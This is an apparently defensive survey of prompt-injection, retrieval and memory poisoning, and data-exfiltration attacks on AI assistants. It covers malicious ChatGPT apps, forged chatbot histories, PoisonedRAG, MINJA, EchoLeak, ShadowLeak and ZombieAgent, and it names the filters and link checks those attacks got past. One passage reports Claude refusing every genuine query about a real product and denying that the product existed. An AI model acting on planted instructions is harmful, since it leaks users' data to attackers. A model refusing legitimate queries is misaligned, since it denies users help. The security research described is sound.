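OpenAI launched apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports that the catalogue grew from 122 apps in December to 888 by the following May. Each app runs on its developer's MCP server, and all the apps a user brings into a chat share that chat's context. The shared context lets the user find a flight with one app and add it to a calendar with another, but it also lets text from one app affect how the model uses the next.

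The researchers built two apps, a malicious one that finds tourist attractions and an ordinary one that books hotels. The user asks for viewpoints in Tokyo, and the malicious app returns a genuine list. It also uses a documented function to post a message into the conversation saying that the user really needs hotels in Osaka. When the user later asks for a hotel, ChatGPT searches in Osaka, and the hotel app correctly returns hotels there. The user is likely to blame the hotel app or ChatGPT for the mistake.

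In a second version of the attack, the posted message led ChatGPT to call the hotel app immediately, although the user hadn't asked for a hotel. The malicious app can't call another app's tools, but the model can, which makes the model a confused deputy in David C's sense.

Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models the team tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although GPT-5.2 Thinking required different wording. Wang, Jha and Lin ran several conversations per model but reported only whether each attack worked, not how often. They also wrote both apps themselves and gave the hotel app a single tool. A model choosing among many tools might behave differently.

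The team also found undocumented options that gave a posted message the highest priority and hid it from the user. The basic attack worked without them, and none of the third-party apps in the team's sample used them.

The team tried other ways for an app to influence a conversation with GPT-5.5 Thinking. Instructions in a tool description worked, but when instructions reached the model through one kind of tool result, it resisted every version the researchers tried. Sakib and colleagues found a matching pattern in GPT-5.4, though neither study shows what OpenAI did in training to produce it.

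Wang, Jha and Lin reported their findings to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which at the time treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. The function and its undocumented options were still available to outside developers in May.

### Careless chatbot plug-ins

A careless plug-in maker can also expose a model to attack. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plug-ins that small organisations use to put a customer-service chatbot on their websites. The plug-ins pass messages between visitors and a commercial model. The researchers found them on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024, but when they checked 200 of those sites by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

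Eight of the plug-ins, used by about 8,000 sites, sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each new message and never checked whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor could therefore forge the chatbot's earlier replies. In seven of the eight, the visitor could also add messages that the model received as system instructions. Forged histories made attempts to elicit unintended behaviour, such as writing program code, three to eight times as effective.

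Fifteen plug-ins could collect text from a website for the chatbot to use. They didn't separate the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews, so an attacker could plant instructions by posting a review. To estimate how many real shops were exposed without planting anything themselves, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot based on the most popular plug-in. Thirty-six displayed customer reviews or comments, and the researchers asked their chatbots about specific ones. Thirteen of those chatbots answered with details from the reviews, so text from strangers was reaching the model. The true number may be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss customers. The researchers didn't look for actual attacks on these shops.

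Seven plug-ins gave the collected text to the model as a system message, the highest-ranked type. OpenClaw's developers made a similar mistake when they labelled strangers' group messages as the owner's. In controlled tests, attackers got chatbots to do unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when a plug-in broke the boundaries between roles, compared with 0% to 25% when it kept them. A strictly worded system prompt could block these tasks but gave limited protection against attempts to make the chatbot misuse its tools.

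After Kaya and colleagues warned the plug-in makers about the forged-history problem, the maker of the most widely used plug-in fixed it. The second most widely used plug-in remained vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery. Many of the other makers did not fix the problem.

### Review, signing and pinning

A marketplace can review tools before it lists them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT apps. A human reviewer would probably notice the long, blatant instructions in Invariant Labs' adding tool, but a single sentence that requires a "security check" before any file operation would be harder to distinguish from a real requirement.

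Reviewers also see only what the developer submits. Wang, Jha and Lin found that some ChatGPT apps generate their messages while running, often with text from the developer's server. A hostile developer could submit harmless text and replace it after approval. The researchers never submitted their malicious app to the store, so they don't know whether OpenAI's reviewers would have stopped it.

Pinning is meant to catch changes to a tool after the user approves it. At approval, the application stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's description. If the description changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the application can block the tool or ask the user again. Invariant Labs recommends pinning both the description and the version of the server. This would stop the simplest rug pull, but it doesn't help if the description was malicious when the user approved it. And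 if the tool runs on its maker's computer, the maker can change what it does or returns without changing the description.

A digital signature lets an application verify who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since. This would help against tools with nearly identical names if the application checks the publisher itself instead of leaving the choice to the model. But a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious description, and so can an attacker who obtains an honest publisher's signing key. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify the update channel as where a supply-chain attack persists. An attacker who controls it can send a harmful update to everyone who already trusts the tool.

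An application also needs protection against approved tools that interfere with one another. Invariant Labs recommends stricter controls on the data that passes between servers, and offers its own product for this. A simpler measure is to show users the full arguments of a call before it runs. In the email demonstration, anyone who read them would have seen the attacker's address. Wang, Jha and Lin suggest that ChatGPT ask for confirmation before it calls an app if a different app has just added text to the conversation. That could stop a hotel search that the user never requested. It would be less useful in the Osaka attack, where the user asked for a hotel and might approve the search without noticing the city.

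## Retrieved documents and stored memory

The model receives a tool's description in every conversation, but it receives a document from a company's files only if a search selects that document, sometimes from among millions. An attacker who plants a document must therefore get the search to select it to affect an answer. Entries in an assistant's stored memory must also be selected, but the model writes them itself, so one bad input can resurface in a conversation weeks later.

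### How the search works

A RAG system splits each document into short passages, called chunks, before anyone asks a question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million 100-word chunks for a test chatbot. Splitting can make an attack fail by separating the words that make a planted text easy to find from the words that mislead the model. *Confundo* (2026), which presents its own attack for realistic systems, argues that earlier attacks ignored this step and are far more limited in practice than their success rates suggest.

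An encoder then converts each chunk *T* into an embedding *E*(*T*). When a question *Q* arrives, the software converts it too and gives every chunk a score:

score(*Q*, *T*) = sim(*E*(*Q*), *E*(*T*))

Here "sim" measures how closely two lists of numbers agree, usually as the cosine of the angle between them or their dot product. Some systems use one encoder for questions and another for documents. The software ranks the chunks by score and puts the top *k* (often five in research) in the context window with an instruction to answer from them.

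The retrieval score measures only whether a chunk resembles the question, regardless of whether the chunk is true, who wrote it or who may read it. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, notes that RAG systems treat retrieved evidence as reliable by default.

A retrieved chunk may contain instructions, which the model may follow for the same reasons it follows instructions in any other tool result. It may instead contain a false statement and no instructions. Defences against one don't necessarily work against the other. *RAGuard* (2026), for example, defends against fabricated facts, and its threat model explicitly excludes planted instructions. Retrieval can also do harm without an attacker, by returning a genuine document that the user has no right to see.

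### Documents the user may not read

Dehghantanha compares this last failure to insecure direct object reference, a familiar website flaw in which a site returns any record a visitor requests without checking whether the visitor is allowed to see it. A RAG system can easily develop the same flaw. The indexing software has to read every document, so it usually runs under an account with wide access. It copies the text into the index, but the index lacks the original file's permissions unless the engineers copy them too.

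Suppose an employee asks the company assistant how bonuses work, and the closest match is a spreadsheet of her colleagues' salaries. The file server would have blocked her from opening it, but the index stores the text without recording who may read it. The assistant could therefore show her the salaries even if she didn't know the file existed.

The remedy is to look up what the user may read when the question arrives and remove everything else before the model sees it. Filtering before ranking still leaves *k* passages, while filtering afterwards may leave only one or two, or none. The check has to use current permissions, because an index that stored them last month will still give access to someone who has since changed jobs. Telling the model to keep passages confidential is a poor substitute, because they are then in the context window, where a clever question or a planted instruction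 can get the model to reveal them.

This check is ordinary software, so engineers can test it exhaustively, unlike the model's judgement. But it does nothing against a planted passage in a document the user is allowed to read.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

For a planted passage to work, the search must select it and the model must then act on it. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Together they give the chance of success:

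P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

In this hypothetical example, a shop's assistant answers questions using help pages and customer forum posts. An attacker wants it to give out a false telephone number for refunds, and plants one or more forum posts containing that number. All the figures in this table are invented. "Retrieved" means that at least one planted post is among the top *k*.

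| Posts planted | *k* | P(retrieved) | P(acted on, given retrieved) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 5 | 5 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 5 | 10 | 98% | 50% | 49% |

A larger *k* makes a planted post more likely to be among the results, but it also brings in more genuine pages with the correct number, so it can help either the attacker or the defender. Planting more posts helps the attacker because at least one is more likely to appear, and several together may outnumber the genuine pages.

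#### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues published the first systematic attack of this kind in early 2024. They chose 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, then picked a wrong answer and planted five texts for each question. One part of each text was designed to match the question, and another supported the wrong answer. The simulated attacker couldn't read the database or send queries to the retriever or the model.

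With a database of 2,681,468 genuine passages, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, using either Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4. The automatic scoring counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer as a success. When the researchers checked the replies by hand, the figure for GPT-4 was 92%.

Their comparison with cruder attacks shows why both conditions matter. These results are for PaLM 2, with *k* set to five:

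| What the attacker planted | Planted share of retrieved passages | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Text designed to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

Text that only repeated the question filled the search results but had almost no effect on the answers. Text that contained only the false claim made up about half of the retrieved passages and still changed most of the answers, so an attacker doesn't have to crowd out all the genuine text. The false claim also worked slightly better than the instruction, and a filter that looks for commands wouldn't catch it.

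The attack's success rate rose with the number of planted passages until there were as many as the system retrieved, then levelled off. It fell when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, the attack succeeded on 52% to 72% of the questions, depending on the collection.

#### Whether the threat is overstated

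The size of a database matters less to its resistance to poisoning than how many genuine passages answer the same question. Even in a database of 2.7 million passages, very few bear on any one question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) took five existing question collections and made ten expanded versions with additional relevant text. Most attacks did well on the originals, but all of them became much less effective on the expanded versions. The paper suggests that a company can make its system more robust simply by adding relevant material.

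Other researchers have reduced the attack to one planted document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reported better results than earlier methods under this limit. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the document presents the false answer as a recent change to a fact that used to be true. This method had the highest success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. A method could also influence answers when its documents weren't ranked highest, so a convincing text can make up for a lower rank.

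*ToxicRAG* tested only small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on samples of each database. A frontier model might notice more contradictions between passages, but neither this study nor the older research on GPT-4 shows whether it would. Tests of web search provide better evidence about current models.

### Web search

When an assistant searches the web, anyone can add to the collection it searches. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that called him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship as evidence. Writing it took him 20 minutes, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The OECD's public incident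 monitor records the case in *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

Germain chose a subject that hardly anyone else had written about, hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so no genuine page contradicted his. The same trick would be harder with a well-documented subject, but many commercial questions, such as which small supplier to trust, also have few independent pages about them.

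*SafeSearch* (2025) measured the effect of placing an unreliable website among an agent's search results. Attacks succeeded in 82% to 96% of cases for GPT-4.1 and in 65% to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the test conditions. Their success didn't depend on a particular round of searching, so a later search didn't reliably protect the agent.

Newer models still differ widely. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) gave models search results promoting a made-up "skill", an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, and then asked them to recommend a skill. GPT-5.5 accepted the fabricated skill in 16 of 18 cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 17, while Claude accepted none. In a related set of ten scenarios about OpenClaw, three fake sources agreed on the skill's name, and GPT-5.4-mini gave the user the exact command to install it in all ten.

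Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score is less impressive given how it handled genuine search results for the same ten OpenClaw scenarios. It refused to give a useful answer in all ten, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill path existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. At least on this subject, Claude seems to have rejected the fake skill because it rejected everything. The problem may be specific to OpenClaw, since Claude didn't wrongly dismiss the genuine product in any of 11 tests with other tools. A test of poisoned search results needs a matching set of clean ones, because otherwise a model can score well by being unhelpful.

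### Memory that the model writes

A company decides which documents go into its index, but an assistant with persistent memory adds to its own store as it works. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a cycle that repeats in every session. Let *M*ₜ₋₁ be the contents of memory after the previous session and *x*ₜ the user's new request. The system first retrieves whatever memories seem relevant:

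*c*ₜ = retrieve(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The model works with *c*ₜ in its context window. When the session ends, the system updates the memory from a record of everything that happened, *τ*ₜ, including the results of tool calls:

*M*ₜ = update(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

The update may copy the record, summarise it, extract facts or link it to older entries. Anything an attacker puts in a tool result is part of *τ*ₜ and can enter memory.

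Yang and colleagues give the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window. The saved entry no longer looks like something a stranger wrote. Project configuration files can give coding agents similar standing instructions.

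In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that content ChatGPT read on a user's behalf could make it save false memories about that user. In a later demonstration, a saved instruction caused ChatGPT's Mac application to send subsequent conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but the fix didn't by itself stop untrusted content from creating memories.

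Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary businesses were trying something similar by hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. When a visitor clicks the button, the instructions are meant to add a lasting entry to the memory of the visitor's assistant. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning because the aim is promotion. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* puts the number of companies in the dozens. A biased recommendation does less damage than a stolen file but is harder to notice, because the user may not ask for product advice until a month after requesting the summary.

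#### Poisoning a memory that many people share

Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning among attacks that require access to a system's internal parts, which they consider severe but less practical. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory by asking it questions. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that save past questions and answers in a shared memory and use them as examples when answering any user.

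One target was an agent that looks up hospital records. Over a series of queries, the attacker leads the agent to save examples in which it answers a question about one patient using another patient's file. The saved questions end up looking normal. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these examples and may imitate them.

Across several agents and tasks, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record. The agents then followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of test questions about the victim. This rate ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for a shopping agent based on GPT-4o.

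The attack weakened on the patient records task as other people used the agent. Its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, though it stayed above 80% on the shopping task and another medical task. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a sharper drop in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. When the memory held six genuine records, two of them about the victim, rather than none, the success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with a small Llama model.

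The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, genuine records displaced the malicious ones, whose injection rate fell from 100% to about 27%. With Llama, that rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the genuine examples. The study covers only one pair of patients, and its agent found memories by counting the character changes needed to turn one question into another, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems. Still, two genuine records about the victim stopped most attacks, which suggests that tests on an empty memory overstate the danger.

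#### One poisoned result, many later sessions

*MemoryDojo* tracks a planted instruction for longer. Yang and colleagues combined AgentDojo tasks into sequences of up to 60 sessions, added the attacker's text to one tool result and let the agent continue with ordinary work. They tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. The table covers 93 sequences, each limited to one kind of work, such as banking.

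| Memory system | Sequences in which memory kept the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Sessions that acted on it, once retrieved | Later sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, as in the formula for planted documents. The same model with the same planted text was almost three times as vulnerable with A-MEM as with Graphiti, mostly because of differences in retrieval. Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking sequence the researchers inspected, those facts left out the attacker's text. Mem0 extracts facts before it saves anything, which may be why it often didn't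 save the attacker's text.

Yang and colleagues then had another model repeatedly rewrite the planted text, using feedback from trial runs. The share of later sessions affected rose for all five systems, to 46.3% for Letta and 44.0% for A-MEM. In the session where the agent first read the rewritten text, it carried out the attack in 4% to 26% of the sequences, depending on the memory system. The rate in later sessions was higher for every system, partly because the rewriting process rewarded effects in later sessions. Even so, a test that stops after the first session would badly underestimate such an attack.

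The instruction also spread within memory. When an agent retrieved and followed it, the system could save that action as a new memory. In about 40% of the later A-MEM sessions that retrieved the original version of the text, at least some of it came from an entry that the system had since created or rewritten. Deleting the first bad entry may therefore leave others behind. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries that agree can also make an instruction look like an established requirement.

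A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack here too. When the researchers filled memory with about 50 earlier conversations, only 5.3% of later sessions were affected in Memora, the most vulnerable system, and none were in Letta. But 45.2% of the Memora sequences still contained at least one affected session, which is enough for an attacker who wants a single payment. All five systems are open-source and are built by developers into their own agents, so the results don't show how the built-in memory of ChatGPT or Claude would perform.

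### Filtering, labelling and reviewing

The most direct defence against planted documents is to control who can add to the index. A company that indexes only manuals written by its own staff keeps out most outsiders, though not a dishonest employee. The chatbots that Kaya and colleagues studied became exposed when their plug-ins collected customer reviews along with product descriptions. An assistant that searches the web can't restrict its sources this tightly without becoming much less useful.

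Filters that examine the text itself have done worse. Zou and colleagues tried to detect planted texts by their perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model. Because a language model had written the planted claims, they looked about as natural as genuine passages. Removing duplicates had no effect, and rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%. *RAGuard* includes a check on whether the model's answers remain stable, but the paper acknowledges that this check is not useful for matters of opinion, where several answers may be acceptable. Product recommendations are often matters of opinion.

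Dong and colleagues had similar trouble when they asked GPT-4o to screen queries for their memory attack. A prompt written for the hospital agent caught 131 of 135 malicious queries to that agent but none of the 135 to the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 of the 135 hospital queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave memories trust scores that declined with age, and found that a strict threshold could reject every entry while a loose one missed subtle attacks. Other defenses filter each memory as the system saves it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that these filters become much less effective when the attack goes beyond a plainly corrupted entry, for example when an entry stays dormant until a certain context triggers it.

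Access checks help protect memory as well as documents. If each user has a separate memory, a MINJA attacker can poison only their own, unless they take over someone else's account. The drawback is that staff no longer benefit from one another's past queries. Separate memories would not have stopped the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because victims deliver the instruction themselves when they click.

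Provenance labels record where a passage or memory came from. They address the central weakness of memory, that a stranger's sentence can come to look like the user's own preference. The label has to survive every summary and rewrite, and an entry that combines the user's words with a web page's should carry the label of the less trusted source. *ToxicRAG*, whose planted documents cite invented authorities, leaves provenance defences for future work. A label that only the model reads may not achieve much, since Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its markers. Labels are more promising when ordinary software enforces them, for instance by not letting a memory that came from an email determine where a payment goes.

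Users can also review what an assistant remembers. This works best if the assistant asks before saving something, while the user still knows what she was doing. If she had only asked for a summary, a request to remember a preferred supplier would look odd. She has much less to go on when reviewing a list of several hundred entries months later, and a false preference can be short and plausible. Systems that condense many conversations in the background, as ChatGPT's does, have no obvious moment to ask.

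An assistant could save less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories eagerly improves performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. A developer could reasonably let an assistant save what the user types but not what it reads in emails and web pages. The assistant would then have to look up some useful details again, such as a delivery date in a supplier's message.

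## How private data leaves the system

An assistant that obeys a planted instruction may collect passwords or salary records, but the attacker has stolen nothing until the data reaches a place they can read. Security researchers call this last step exfiltration. Some attacks don't require it. The marketing email that hid a deadline, for example, only had to change what the assistant did. When researchers report an attack that does leak data, the developer usually blocks the route the data took.

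### Willison's three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: the assistant has access to private data, it reads untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker might control), and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out.

A single tool can meet more than one condition. An email tool gives the assistant access to private messages and also lets anyone who knows the user's address send it text. Willison's example of a tool that met all three is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An agent using that server could read comments that strangers had posted on a public project, open the user's private code and publish proposed changes containing that code. A user can create the same combination by connecting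 several separate tools, and no single vendor can then prevent it.

Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions. Gray Swan's competition suggests that how easily this works depends on the model. But an attacker can send many emails, and Willison says a filter that catches 95% of attacks would be a failure by the standards of web security. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, however persuasive the planted text is. The first two are usually the reason for having an assistant, so developers tend to work on the third, a way to send data out. Willison lists 14 leaks of this kind between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from ChatGPT to Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took.

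### The ways out

Most of these leaks use a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page sends its full address to the website, and that websites commonly log these requests. An attacker can therefore steal a private detail by getting a model to write it into an address on a website the attacker runs. Once any software requests that address, the detail is in the attacker's log, even if the page doesn't exist.

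The user's own chat window can send private data out. Many chat windows display images in the model's answer by fetching them from whatever address the model wrote, so any private data in the address leaves as soon as the answer appears. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes its author's 2023 reports of this flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI and in Bing Chat to Microsoft. Microsoft restricted image loading that May. OpenAI acted in December, but ChatGPT still loaded images from outside sites after checking whether each one was "safe", a solution Willison (2023) found odd.

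An ordinary link carries data in the same way, but the user normally has to click it. Chat applications such as Slack and Telegram can automatically fetch a preview of any link in a message. The security company PromptArmor warns that when an agent replies through one of these applications, fetching the preview can send the data without a click. It found that OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when used through Telegram.

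An agent with a web tool can also make the request itself, often from the provider's servers, so the user may not see an image or a link.

An assistant can leak data without using a web address if it can write to something the attacker can read, such as a calendar event or a public code project. The security company Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, warns that any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to may become a way out. This works only if the attacker can read what the model writes, which depends on how the company using the model shares its data.

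### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and the company files they can open. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal some of this material by sending one email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim's account.

The email looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot about an internal project. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, which puts the instructions and the private data in the same context window. Copilot follows the instructions and writes sensitive details into the address of an image. Loading the image sends those details to the attacker's server. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click anything,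 although she does have to ask Copilot a question.

Microsoft had three defences: a classifier that looked for injections in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved domains. Aim's researchers got past all three. The browser rule failed because one of the approved domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, and the Teams service then passed the data on.

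Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The public record of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives it a critical severity score of 9.3. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and one type of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside correspondence in some contexts. Those options remove Willison's second condition, but Copilot then can't use a supplier's email to answer a question about a delivery.

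EchoLeak was a demonstration on a live product, and Microsoft says it found no evidence of anyone using the flaw against real customers. Reddy and Gujral overstate its effect and novelty when they describe it as the first known case of attackers "weaponizing" a prompt injection to take data from a product in use. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products, and the 2023 image flaw in ChatGPT hadn't required a click either.

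### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on users who had connected the mode to Gmail and let it search the web, which met all three conditions. The researchers sent an email with instructions that the recipient might not see, for instance because they were in white text on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read the instructions, found an employee's name and home address in another message, and opened a URL containing both.

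The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have detected it with security software that monitors its own computers and network. Nothing appeared on the user's screen either. Radware observed that ChatGPT restricted which sites it would display images from, but found no comparable restriction on which sites the agent could open.

The agent's training made the attack harder. The agent recognised the first, plainly worded versions as malicious, and later it sometimes refused to open the address or left out the personal details. Radware says the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The company sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, although OpenAI acknowledged the flaw. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and found in early August that OpenAI had fixed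 it. OpenAI marked it as resolved on 3 September.

#### What the first fix left open

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI prevented ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT could still open an address it found, but could no longer add data to it, such as a name. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the ShadowLeak team got data out anyway. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete addresses, and the model leaked the data by opening the addresses that corresponded to it.

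This works because any choice that an attacker can observe carries information. A choice among *n* equally likely addresses conveys log₂ *n* bits, or five bits for 32 addresses. A series of choices can convey a whole message even though no address contains anything private. OpenAI had stopped the model from putting data in the text of an address, but the model could still leak data through its choice of which addresses to request.

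Radware reported ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a January 2026 article, ChatGPT no longer opens links from emails, with exceptions such as links in a well-known public index. Radware had also shown that the attack could continue in later chats through ChatGPT's memory. In another version, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same message to new victims.

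OpenAI described its more general rule on 28 January 2026. ChatGPT may automatically open an address that a crawler has already recorded on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT has to try another site or show the user a warning. OpenAI decided not to rely on a list of trusted sites, partly because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, a weakness similar to the one that Aim exploited in Teams. It also feared that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them without thinking.

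OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. In principle, an agent's choice of which public pages to visit could still reveal private information to whoever runs those pages.

In July 2026 Willison described how researchers had obtained a user's name, home city and employer from Claude through the links it followed on a website. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem, stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links inside the pages it fetches. This closes the channel, but the tool can no longer move from page to page as a person would.

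#### No known victims

Both Radware reports describe only the company's own tests. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary stating that data thefts "had already occurred" before the fix. Radware's report mentions no victims, so the thefts in the summary were probably Radware's demonstrations. The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because a victim would have had little chance of noticing a request sent from OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI was in a much better position to look for such requests.

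### A calendar invitation in Gemini

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that let an attacker extract private data through Google Calendar. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes how the attacker sends an ordinary invitation with instructions written in its description. The instructions stay there until the user asks Gemini a question such as whether she is free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini reads the relevant events, including the attacker's.

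In Miggo's test, Gemini summarised the user's meetings for that day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It then told the user that the time was free. In many company calendar set-ups, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

The attack met Willison's third condition without contacting an outside website, so a check on web addresses would not have stopped it. The data could reach the attacker only if the attacker could see the new event. If nobody else could read the calendar, Gemini might have followed the same instructions without revealing anything to the attacker. Asking the user to approve the event before Gemini created it could have exposed the attack, if the request showed the full description.

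Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but that model didn't stop the attack. Miggo attributes this to the attack's wording, which resembled a request a user might make. Google confirmed the flaw and mitigated it, though Miggo doesn't describe the change. This too was a demonstration, and Miggo reports no theft from real users and gives no success rate.

### How often an injection becomes a leak

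For data to leave through a web request, the model must follow the planted instruction and not refuse to send private data, and the request must pass the software's checks. As with planted documents, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, measured the first of these steps on ChatGPT 5.3. They asked it to summarise a web page that contained instructions from an attacker. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 121 of 168 attempts (72%) with a new technique, but in only 4 of 136 (3%) with an older one. A test that used only the older technique would have made ChatGPT look far safer than it was. Both figures are success rates for injections, and no private data left the system in this experiment.

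A separate experiment tested the whole chain on ChatGPT 5.2, using a fictitious birthday as the private data. On 3 February 2026, the researchers' server logged three requests within five seconds, the last containing the birthday. This shows that a leak was possible, but the study gives no success rate for the full chain. The chain also depended on a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to send personal data, so its overall success rate could be well below 72%.

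The attacks used Korean text, and Yang, Na and Choi noticed that small differences in tone affected the results. They assumed that the attacker could predict the user's request, which is realistic for a request such as "summarise this page" but less realistic for a longer or more personal task.

ChatGPT sent out the made-up user's birthday six days after OpenAI published its rule about public addresses. An address containing that birthday should not have been in a public index, so the rule should have led to a warning or a refusal. The study doesn't explain why ChatGPT made the request. The protection may not yet have covered that version of ChatGPT, or it may have failed.

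Researchers were still finding such leaks in August 2026. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes attacks demonstrated in the same week against Microsoft 365 Copilot and xAI's Grok. The attack on Grok still worked when the article appeared on 20 August, although xAI had known about it since June.

### Asking the user or switching channels off

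OpenAI also has a system called Safe Url, described in its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, which tries to detect when ChatGPT would send information from the conversation to a third party. The system then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Asking for confirmation lets the user see the data before it leaves, which none of the attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT or Gemini allowed. Both safeguards depend on the system recognising the data, and confirmation also depends on the user reading the warning.

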